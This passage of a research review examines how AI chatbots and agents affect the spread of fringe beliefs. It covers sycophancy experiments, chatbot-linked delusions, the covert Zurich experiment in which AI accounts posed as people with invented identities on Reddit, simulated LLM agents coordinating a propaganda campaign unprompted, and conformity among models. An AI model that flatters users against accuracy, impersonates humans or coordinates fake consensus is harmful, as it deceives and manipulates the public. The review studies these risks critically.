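Agreement with an AI seems to level off sooner than trust in it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed misinformation with an AI over a month. Their rate of agreement with it rose from 20.9 per cent at the start to 28.5 per cent in week four, but the change after week two could have been due to chance. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found a similar pattern within single conversations. Participants changed their position less often as the exchange went on, and seldom did so after about 20 turns.

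The threshold depends heavily on how quickly the effect of repeated conversations levels off. If every conversation added 12 points, the resident who rates the rumour at 40 and will adopt it at 70 would need three conversations and no neighbours. If the first conversation added 12 points and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 24 points. The resident would get no higher than 64 and would still need one neighbour.

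A direct test would measure belief in the same fringe claim after each of several conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In this study, 770 Italians talked to an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation, and rated after each session how much it had changed their opinion. But no group had a neutral conversation for comparison, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to the AI.

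According to the review *Playing with the dials of belief*, longer conversation histories also make chatbots more likely to adopt a user's framing and agree with it. Tailoring and repetition could then matter mainly because they encourage the chatbot to agree with the user, rather than because they add arguments.

### What sycophancy looks like

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users regardless of accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If a user asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", it will probably agree, and it will probably also agree if the user asks whether they are getting shorter.

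Researchers can measure a model's tendency to agree with users by asking it the same question twice, as in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The second time, they add a line such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong. If the model was right at first but then switches to X, the user's opinion caused the error.

Sycophancy can also take the form of paltering, when an AI selects true evidence that fits what its user already thinks.

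### How agreement produces certainty

Batista and Griffiths worked out what would happen to a perfectly rational user who mistook such evidence for a fair sample. The user follows Bayes' rule, which in this case is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the rumour is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose 60 per cent of households would report drowsiness if the water contained a sedative, and 30 per cent if it didn't. The water is clean, but a resident thinks the rumour has a 40 per cent chance of being true and asks an AI about it.

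An impartial AI describes ten households picked at random. Typically three report drowsiness and seven don't, which lowers the resident's belief to about 10 per cent. A sycophantic AI picks ten households to match the mix expected if the rumour were true, so six report drowsiness and four don't. This raises the resident's belief to 82 per cent, even though every report is genuine.

If the resident had suggested that the water was safe, the same AI would have lowered belief in the rumour to about 10 per cent. Batista and Griffiths proved that these effects cancel out on average when people voice each idea in proportion to how strongly they believe it. In a town where everyone starts at 40 per cent, about 40 in 100 residents would suggest the rumour and become more convinced, while the other 60 would suggest the opposite and become more sceptical.

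Average belief would hardly change, but about 40 per cent of residents would now be above 70, the level at which the resident in the earlier example adopts the rumour. This result depends on people voicing the rumour, which someone who has never taken it seriously is unlikely to do.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by showing 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asking them to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. An AI then gave participants more examples over three rounds.

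When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent when GPT-5.1 behaved normally. The random examples often contradicted people's guesses, so their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points on a 100-point scale. With the normal GPT-5.1, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. This version had much the same effect as one told to confirm whatever people guessed.

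Few people care much about a number puzzle, and the participants' only source of evidence was the AI. The small rise in their confidence matters less than the fact that it didn't fall. Because the AI chose examples that fitted their guesses, they didn't see the evidence that would have made them doubt.

### Experiments on real opinions

Agreement has a similar effect on political attitudes. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Short conversations with chatbots told to agree made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots told to challenge people had the opposite effect, but participants preferred the agreeable ones and considered them unbiased.

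*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the last experiment, in which some chatbots supplied facts while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Flattery may therefore bring people back to a chatbot without doing much to change their minds.

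The same can happen in private disputes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose AI did not automatically take their side.

These experiments mostly compare an agreeable AI with a challenging one, a contrast that exaggerates what ordinary chatbots do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no advice in 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. The 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning. The standard AI was clearly sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument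 supported the participant's leaning.

Even so, talking to the AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also gave them useful information, including points they had not considered. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no AI. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82.3 per cent had expected the standard AI to drive people apart.

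Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, and found one from only some of the models told to agree or disagree. The harm from sycophancy therefore depends on what else the AI tells people. In the number puzzle, the AI mostly gave examples that fitted people's guesses, while in the decision tasks it also gave reasons to reconsider. A conversation about a fringe belief could resemble either case, depending on whether the AI mentions the evidence against the belief.

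An AI's agreeable manner can also hide an attempt to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. GPT-4o was sycophantic in nearly all the conversations, but it still moved people towards whichever position the researchers had assigned it. Without an assigned position, it moved them towards feminism.

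Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, but this is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because so few of the conversations lacked it. The experiment does show that an AI can validate people while leading them away from their initial view.

### Users drawn into delusions

Journalists and doctors have described people whose delusions began or worsened while they were talking to chatbots. Some exchanges lasted hours or days, and Batista and Griffiths note that users often came away feeling they had made a great discovery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger.

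The review *Characterizing the spiral* describes research on chat logs by Moore and colleagues, who found that users tended to keep talking after a chatbot endorsed a delusion, gave it grand significance or misrepresented its own abilities. These replies may have encouraged users to continue, but people with stronger delusions may also write more and receive more of these replies.

Case reports can't show how common this is, because people write up cases when something went wrong, and nobody counts the similar conversations that ended harmlessly. The reports also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since some users may have turned to it because they were already becoming ill. Clinical delusions are also different from fringe beliefs. A person can believe a conspiracy theory without being ill, and many delusions concern only the person who has them, so these are unlikely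 to spread.

Simulations show that the feedback is at least possible. In *Technological folie à deux*, researchers had a chatbot talk to a simulated user who was worried because colleagues had not invited him to lunch. Each side's replies made the other's more paranoid. But the researchers had built biases such as motivated reasoning into the simulated user, which made this outcome more likely.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users without such biases. They started out undecided and updated their beliefs rationally, but did not account for the chatbot's sycophancy. Some became at least 99 per cent certain of a false claim. This could also happen with a chatbot that made things up at random, but it was more common with one that invented evidence to match the user's current belief.

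The philosopher Lucy Osler (2026) argues that users and chatbots can build false beliefs together. She draws on distributed cognition, the idea that thinking can take place partly in the tools a person uses, such as a notebook that serves as memory. A notebook only stores what its owner writes, but if the resident tells a chatbot about feeling drowsy, the chatbot can suggest a motive for the water company, connect the drowsiness to last month's roadworks and help write a timeline. *When the market asks no price* summarises Osler as arguing that users come to "hallucinate with AI", without the correction that another person would usually provide.

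This describes a mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs. The mechanism also depends on the chatbot agreeing with the user, whereas AIs told to debunk conspiracy theories have lowered belief in them.

### People argue back less

People may also resist an AI less than they resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that argued against their initial view. Some believed the model was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

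Participants in related pilot studies thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they saw its position as fixed. Those who saw it that way would have little reason to argue with it.

Salvi and colleagues similarly found that participants who thought they had debated an AI had 37.4 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent. But the causation could be reversed, since a very good argument might make people suspect that an AI had written it.

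A conversational style may also make people less wary. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which an AI gave 477 people false health information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the AI was more conversational. Those who clicked a button to check it became more sceptical, but a warning icon alone made no difference.

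A resident who would interrupt a neighbour's story about the sedative might therefore let an AI finish. This would help an AI that debunks the rumour as much as one that promotes it. But people probably care more about a conspiracy theory than about when to exercise, and some committed believers did argue back in the debunking experiments.

### New believers or firmer ones

Tailoring has the best support as a way to lower the threshold at which someone adopts a belief. Hackenburg and colleagues measured its effect precisely in conversations designed to change people's minds, but the effect is so small that it would rarely replace even one human endorser. Repetition might do more, but the evidence is mostly about trust in the AI and agreement during conversations, and it suggests that the gains soon shrink.

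Agreement has stronger effects on certainty, but they depend on what the user already thinks. A sycophantic AI will tell a convinced sceptic that the rumour is nonsense, which, if anything, raises that person's threshold for believing it. It can create new believers only among people who already lean towards the rumour or are curious enough to suggest it. To persuade anyone else, an AI has to disagree with them.

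Firmer believers could still help a belief spread without lowering anyone's threshold, if certainty keeps them talking about it longer. In the earlier random-network example, each believer stayed influential for five rounds and won over an average of 0.86 others. A sixth round would raise that average to 1.03, enough for the belief to keep spreading. An AI that made believers lose interest after four rounds would lower it to 0.70.

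## Can AI take the place of several human endorsers?

An AI that people know is an AI can probably do part of what a human endorser does, mainly by making a claim more credible. Groups of AIs that agree sometimes persuade people more than a single AI does, but the experiments are small and don't cover fringe beliefs. An AI that poses as many people could do more, because it could make a belief look more common than it is.

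In a complex contagion, whether a person adopts a belief depends on how many distinct sources they have heard it from. If people think of a chatbot as a tool, like a search engine, it may not count as a source. But it could also count as one more acquaintance, and several chatbots could count as several acquaintances.

### What a known machine can offer

Centola and Macy give four reasons for waiting for several sources, and a chatbot can address credibility best because it can supply evidence. But a second human source also helps because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that a developer can easily build several AI agents from the same data, so the number that agree is not evidence of whether they are right. If ten chatbots all drew on the same leaflet about the sedative, a careful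 resident should count them as one source.

It is more doubtful that AI can provide the legitimacy that several human endorsers do. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how closely people answering moral dilemmas followed suggestions from a human group, an AI that gave reasons and an AI that did not. Their answers differed from the suggested ones by an average of 1.12 points with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the human group and the AI that gave reasons could easily be due to chance.

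However, 56 per cent of the spoken answers in the human group differed sharply from what the same participants wrote on their own forms, compared with 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons. Many people apparently told the group something they didn't privately believe. An AI may therefore influence private belief about as well as a group does without creating the same pressure to agree in public.

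A chatbot also gives little assurance that others will act. It could tell a resident that 400 households have promised to stop paying the water company, but the resident would then be relying on those households, not the chatbot.

An AI can be a real partner when the task consists only of words. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired players at random for 40 rounds and had them describe the same abstract shape. After each round, players saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. When AI agents made up an eighth of the players, the group's final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in an all-human group. When they made up a third, the descriptions were 23 per cent less alike. Agreement was strong again when agents made up three quarters of the group, but by then people had moved towards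 the agents' wording. People at first resisted wording from partners they believed were AI, but gradually adopted it as it became the norm.

Agreeing with a machine has a direct benefit here, as it did in the game where players earned money for using the same name. Refusing to pay a bill is different, because only other customers can share the risk.

We have the least evidence about shared emotion. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, some people who talked to groups of agents said they wanted to fit in. That is very different from the anger that builds at a packed public meeting as each speaker stirs up the next.

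### One AI or several

In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment, participants went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer in 37 per cent of trials, even though the right answer was easy to see. Attempts to repeat this with robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one that found no significant conformity and another, with a different set-up, that did find it.

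Song and colleagues tested whether several chatbots are more persuasive than one. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, and told everyone that the agents were AIs. The arguments were the same in every condition, so only the number of apparent speakers changed. When the agents disagreed with participants, those who talked to three moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one moved an average of 0.16 points away from it.

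Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants who talked to five moved further from the agents' position. The advantage of three agents appeared for only one of the two topics. Each group had about 30 people, so the result is suggestive at best.

Agreement between AIs may matter more than their number. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people predicted facts about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made a first guess, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Larger panels did not consistently make people rely on the AIs more, but unanimity made a large difference in panels of three.

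| Prediction task | Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | Switched to the majority's answer when one AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Wanting a second date | 63% | 35% |

Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize whether the AIs agreed with each other. The AIs probably agreed more often on easier cases, where participants might have been readier to change their minds anyway. Still, the pattern resembles what happens in human groups, where a single dissenter can break the pressure to conform.

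Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, randomly assigned the pattern of agreement among three AI agents. Each of the 127 participants discussed a factual claim and a question of values with the agents in a group chat. On the factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, and least when one opposed and two supported the participant. The difference was clearer in the size of the changes than in their direction. On questions of values, the pattern of agreement mattered much less.

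When the agents sounded scripted or repetitive, participants often concluded that the agents were working together and held their original opinion more firmly. A group of AI agents therefore seems to have the influence of a crowd only while its members appear to think independently.

### Human and AI endorsers together

No published experiment appears to have varied both the number of people endorsing a fringe belief and an AI's support for it. Without one, we can't tell whether two neighbours and a chatbot have the same effect as three neighbours.

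The closest test of this looked at encouragement on the discussion site Reddit. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) selected 2,442 harmless posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users. They gave most of these posts and comments an award from an account that looked like either an ordinary person or an obvious bot. A short message with the award praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral sense, or explained that the post had won a lottery.

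None of the awards made people more active. Users who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than users who received nothing, but this could be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. Recipients were more likely to reply to the human account than to the bot.

Each user received one endorsement of something they had written, so the experiment can't show whether a bot's endorsement can substitute for a friend's. It does suggest that a machine's approval means less to people when it comes without an argument.

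### Invented endorsers

An AI that poses as a person avoids these doubts about machines. Suppose a resident will believe the sedative rumour once three people have endorsed it. One real neighbour endorses it, and an AI uses two fake accounts in the town's online group to complain of drowsiness. The resident counts three endorsers and believes the rumour.

The resident's threshold is still three, but the two fake accounts have raised the number of apparent believers. A researcher who knew they were fake would see the resident adopt the rumour after hearing from one real person, and might wrongly conclude that the threshold had fallen to one.

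The distinction matters if the fakes are exposed. The resident's count then drops to one, which gives them a reason to reconsider that someone whose threshold had really fallen to one would not have. But exposure may come too late if the rumour has already passed its tipping point, as with the temporary campaign in Easton.

The 2017 experiment with Twitter bots suggests that people can respond to bots as separate sources, at least when deciding whether to share a harmless hashtag. Those bots did not hold conversations, as language models can. An experiment on Reddit showed how language models present themselves when posing as humans.

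### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team described the work in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), but dropped plans to publish the full study after a public outcry.

Moderators later released an archive of the accounts' comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify the archive's 1,532 comments and had people check samples of the results.

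| Feature of the AI accounts' comments | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claimed a personal identity | 42.9% |
| Appealed to what other people think or expect | 15.5% |

The identities and experiences were all invented. They included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed report that human commenters on the forum rely on authority much less, and usually cite their own experience when they do. That comparison draws on earlier studies of the forum, not on human replies in the same discussions.

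These accounts mostly posed as credible individuals and rarely as members of a majority. Their 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so hardly anyone could have seen several of the accounts in the same discussion. We can therefore learn a lot from the experiment about how an AI can pass as one well-informed human source, but very little about fake crowds.

It is also weak evidence of how persuasive such a source is. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, in the team's draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users gave a comment the award that marks a changed view. But people on this forum have asked to be challenged, and the award is a public gesture that may not match what they privately believe. The archive may also be incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI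 to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments.

The ethical objections were severe. Users had not agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI accounts. The researchers had used software to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. They told the moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts.

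According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned the team that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) adds that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning.

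Critics raised a scientific problem too. The researchers could not be sure that the users who replied to their accounts were human.

### Agents that coordinate by themselves

A false crowd needs accounts that support one another, which used to take a lot of human work. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether AI agents could do this on their own in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten agents on an imitation of X had the goal of promoting a political candidate and a hashtag, while another 40 played ordinary users. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents.

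In one version, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they regularly discussed tactics and voted on a plan as well.

| What the campaigners had | Re-shares that went to teammates' posts | Original posts with the hashtag | Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | 82% | 42% | 0.75 |
| A goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 47% | 1.02 |
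| A goal, a list and joint planning | 94% | 54% | 1.19 |

The AI campaigners promoted one another almost as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Nobody had told them how to coordinate. One agent's stated reason for choosing to re-share a post was that several teammates already had, and this kind of re-sharing builds a false consensus.

The ordinary users in this simulation were also language models, so the study shows that agents can produce the appearance of wide support, but not that people would believe it. Simulated users who already sympathised with the campaign picked up the hashtag quickly, while opponents needed many more exposures. Each version of the simulation also ran only three times.

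The coordinated campaigners wrote posts that resembled one another much more closely than ordinary agents' posts did, and they re-shared the same material about three times as consistently. The researchers suggest that platforms could catch such groups by looking at how accounts behave together instead of judging each post separately.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that such swarms could become a serious political threat. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared aim in varied ways and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. Their main concern is "synthetic consensus". People often judge a claim by how many others seem to accept it, and they assume that those people decided independently. A swarm's agents could appear independent while working together. Real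 people might then repeat the claim to friends, who would have no reason to suspect that a machine was involved.

This argument fits threshold models well. A swarm could supply the second and third endorsers that a fringe belief lacks, even among people who don't know any real believers. Its members would also seem more independent than the scripted agents that Lee and Lee's participants came to distrust.

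But this is still an argument about what could happen. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional, and say that platform design, market incentives and growing public scepticism will affect them. They also describe an earlier, human-run campaign that failed. Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence American Twitter users in 2016, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to overcome the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. But cheaper posts would not by themselves reach people outside that 1 per cent. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still described swarms as a plausible near-future development whose full capabilities were emerging.

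### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling users this makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults each talked to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

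| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of participants in every group realised they had talked to an AI. Disclosing the intent cut the shift roughly in half and led people to argue back more.

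The experiment does not show that labels are useless on social media. A label on an invented resident's post would tell readers something they didn't know, and they would count one fewer endorser. But a swarm's operators have good reason not to label its posts, so the platform would have to find the accounts before it could label them.

A general warning can reduce a chatbot's influence even when it doesn't mention that chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation, some participants read a short notice saying that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present evidence selectively. Pooled across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval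 36.8 to 59.5), though this averaged only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the AI would take to the warning made no significant difference.

Such a reduction could affect thresholds. In the earlier example, a conversation with an AI had a 12-point effect, which reduced the number of neighbours a resident needed from three to two. If a warning halves the effect to 6 points, the resident needs three again.

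Neither experiment covered conspiracy theories, and Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. The warnings could also weaken honest persuasion. Encouragingly, participants' overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, but none of them talked to an AI that was correcting a false belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned of the chatbot's purpose thought less of the campaign behind it, which could deter a health service from being open about a debunking chatbot.

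### When people stop trusting the crowd

If fake accounts become common, people may stop treating online endorsements as evidence of what others believe. Fake crowds would then stop being persuasive, and real fringe believers would also find it harder to win people over.

The model of Easton gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose residents give each apparent believer only a fraction w of the weight they used to. With s as the artificial share of voices, real adoption comes to rest where

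r = F(w[s + (1 − s)r])

When residents take every voice at face value, w is 1 and an artificial share of 0.4 per cent tips the town. The share needed rises to 1.2 per cent if they discount endorsements by a tenth, and to about 12 per cent if they discount them by half. Discounting by half also lowers adoption without any fakes from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent. Mild suspicion would therefore protect somewhat against a small share of fakes, but residents would need to be much more suspicious to resist a large one.

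This calculation assumes that residents doubt only the believers. If they doubt everyone online equally, the believers' share of the remaining voices stays the same, so the effect on anyone whose threshold is a share of voices doesn't change. Someone whose threshold is a number of people would still become harder to convince. For example, a resident who needs three endorsers but counts each online voice as half a person would need six online endorsers.

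Suspicion could also protect a fringe belief that already has a following. Believers could dismiss real critics as bots, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may use such false accusations to discredit opponents. They add that some bot operators might welcome exposure, because it spreads doubt about everyone else.

People who distrust public forums may move to private groups where they know the other members. These groups would be harder for invented accounts to join, but members would also hear from fewer outsiders. In network-model terms, clusters would replace long ties.

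Nobody has measured how much people already discount online endorsements because of AI. The resistance among Lee and Lee's participants shows that suspicion can lead to such discounting, but they knew they were talking to machines. Discounting endorsements would also do little against a chatbot that persuades people in private with evidence, since that chatbot doesn't rely on endorsements.

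## What happens when AI agents are members of the network themselves?

An AI agent that reads, posts and replies can pick up a claim from its contacts and pass it on, much as a person can. In simulations with older models, agents needed less encouragement than people to adopt an idea, so ideas spread further when agents joined the network. Newer models vary widely in how much they follow their peers, and some hardly do at all. Few experiments have put people and agents in the same network, and those described here did not use fringe beliefs.

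### Agents with lower thresholds than people

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave language models two sets of choices that American volunteers had already faced. One set offered policies for capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, and the other offered new messaging apps. Volunteers could also choose none. Each option came with a list of features, including the percentage of the volunteer's friends who supported the policy or used the app. The researchers made one agent for each volunteer by giving GPT-3.5 or Gemini 1.5 Flash that person's age, gender, education and income. For the policy choices, they also included the person's political views.

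From the choices, Hitz and colleagues estimated how much value each person or agent placed on each feature. The threshold is then

threshold = (value of not adopting − value of the option's other features) / value of each extra percentage point of friends

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the resident who needed neighbours to close a gap in belief. The more weight someone gives to friends, the lower their threshold. In the policy choices, friends' support made up 51.4 per cent of the total importance of all features for the GPT-3.5 agents and 32.4 per cent for the Gemini agents, but only 12.8 per cent for people.

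Hitz and colleagues then simulated spread on 18 real friendship networks from American schools, replacing some of the people with agents. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20 per cent of a network and a random 1 per cent of members had adopted at the start, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in a human-only network, and the messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users. Adding more agents increased the spread further.

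These ratios don't show the starting level, and 2.22 times a small number may still be small. The people and agents in the original experiments never influenced one another. They responded to invented percentages, and the simulation assumed they would respond the same way to real contacts, whether human or AI. Fear of ridicule might also keep people from endorsing a fringe belief, and supporting a carbon policy carries little of that risk.

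### Do newer models still follow the crowd?

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now several generations old. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran a broader test in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that other models had given a particular wrong answer.

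On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, the models replaced 11.2 per cent of their correct answers with a wrong answer when one peer gave it, and 22.8 per cent when four peers did. On factual questions without answer options, the figures were 42.5 and 71.0 per cent.

More peers had more influence, but these averages show no sign of a threshold. Under simple contagion, if each of four peers had an independent 11.2 per cent chance of changing an answer, 38 per cent of the multiple-choice answers would have changed, well above the actual figure. However, the averages mix answers that the models knew well with lucky guesses, which could hide thresholds on individual questions.

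When four peers were wrong, the share of multiple-choice answers that switched ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent across models. Models with more knowledge switched less often, while size made no difference. Because models vary this much, a single threshold for "AI agents" would not be very informative.

Making agents more stubborn also makes them less likely to correct their mistakes. The most effective published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers when peers were wrong. But it also made them correct 15.3 points fewer of their wrong answers when peers were right. An agent protected this way might be less likely to adopt a fringe belief, but harder to talk out of one it already held. Asking models to reason step by step improved both figures, but only on questions whose answers they could work out for themselves.

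A single peer can be more persuasive when it explains its answer. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, paired seven open-weight models on tasks such as judging whether a sentence was sarcastic. Models often dropped their first answer after reading one peer's different answer and explanation. The result depended more on which model read the explanation than on which model wrote it. Models that had answered consistently on their own were no harder to sway.

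*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on to others. More capable models tended to be less susceptible, with some exceptions, and harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The paper calls such ideas a real but currently limited risk.

### Two contacts in ten, or twenty in a hundred

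Threshold models usually assume that people respond to either the number or the share of their contacts who have adopted a belief or behaviour. Agents may follow neither rule, according to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026). The researchers told Mistral 7B, a small model, how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. With two supporters among 10 contacts, it shared at most 1 per cent of the time. With 20 among 100, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, it became more likely than not to share once about six had done so. With 152 contacts, that took between 12 and 18.

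Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations, including the share of initial supporters needed for a post to spread widely. Nobody can measure a human population this thoroughly. Even for agents, the method took about two million queries per post. The results apply to one model with one set of instructions, which told it to maximise engagement. The experiment also measured sharing, which its prompt treated as support.

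### How agents weigh a claim

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured whether agents would accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. They told each agent how many of its 10 peers had accepted the claim and allowed only two replies, "adopt" or "decline". They calculated the chance of adoption from the probabilities the model assigned to the two replies.

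In both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B, the chance that an agent accepted a claim followed an S-shaped curve as the number of peers making it increased. The threshold was the number of peers at which that chance reached 50 per cent. For Mistral, it was 2.1 peers for the claim that Boston would reach 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Qwen needed three expert peers to accept a plausible temperature, but 9.4 peers known for spreading rumours. Agents whose instructions described them as trusting and easily influenced accepted claims from a single peer, while those described as sceptical never accepted them.

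An agent's other beliefs also changed the threshold. After the researchers told an agent about a heatwave, it needed more peers before it would accept a forecast of 22°C. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that plausibility, source and personality all affect the threshold through how well a claim fits what the agent already accepts. Aiyappa and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for people.

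The S-shaped curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers partly wrote it into the agents' instructions. They told their standard agent to act as "a reasonable person" who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false. An agent following those instructions should wait for several peers to accept a claim before accepting it.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also put 30 Qwen agents in networks where each had an average of six contacts and 12 per cent believed the claim at the start. In clustered networks, where overlapping contacts reinforce one another, an average of 67 per cent believed it by the end, compared with 43 per cent in random networks. The gap was smaller with Mistral agents, at 83 per cent in clustered networks and 65 per cent in random ones. They chose a temperature close to the tipping point, where the shape of the network was most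 likely to matter.

### How a consensus outlasts its cause

The same experiment produced hysteresis, the pattern that would keep Easton believing the rumour even if thresholds rose back to their old level. In a simplified example, 100 agents can all see how many of the others believe a claim. Each accepts it when at least 30 per cent of the group believe it, and drops it when fewer do. Somebody then turns a few agents into "zealots", who believe the claim whatever the others think.

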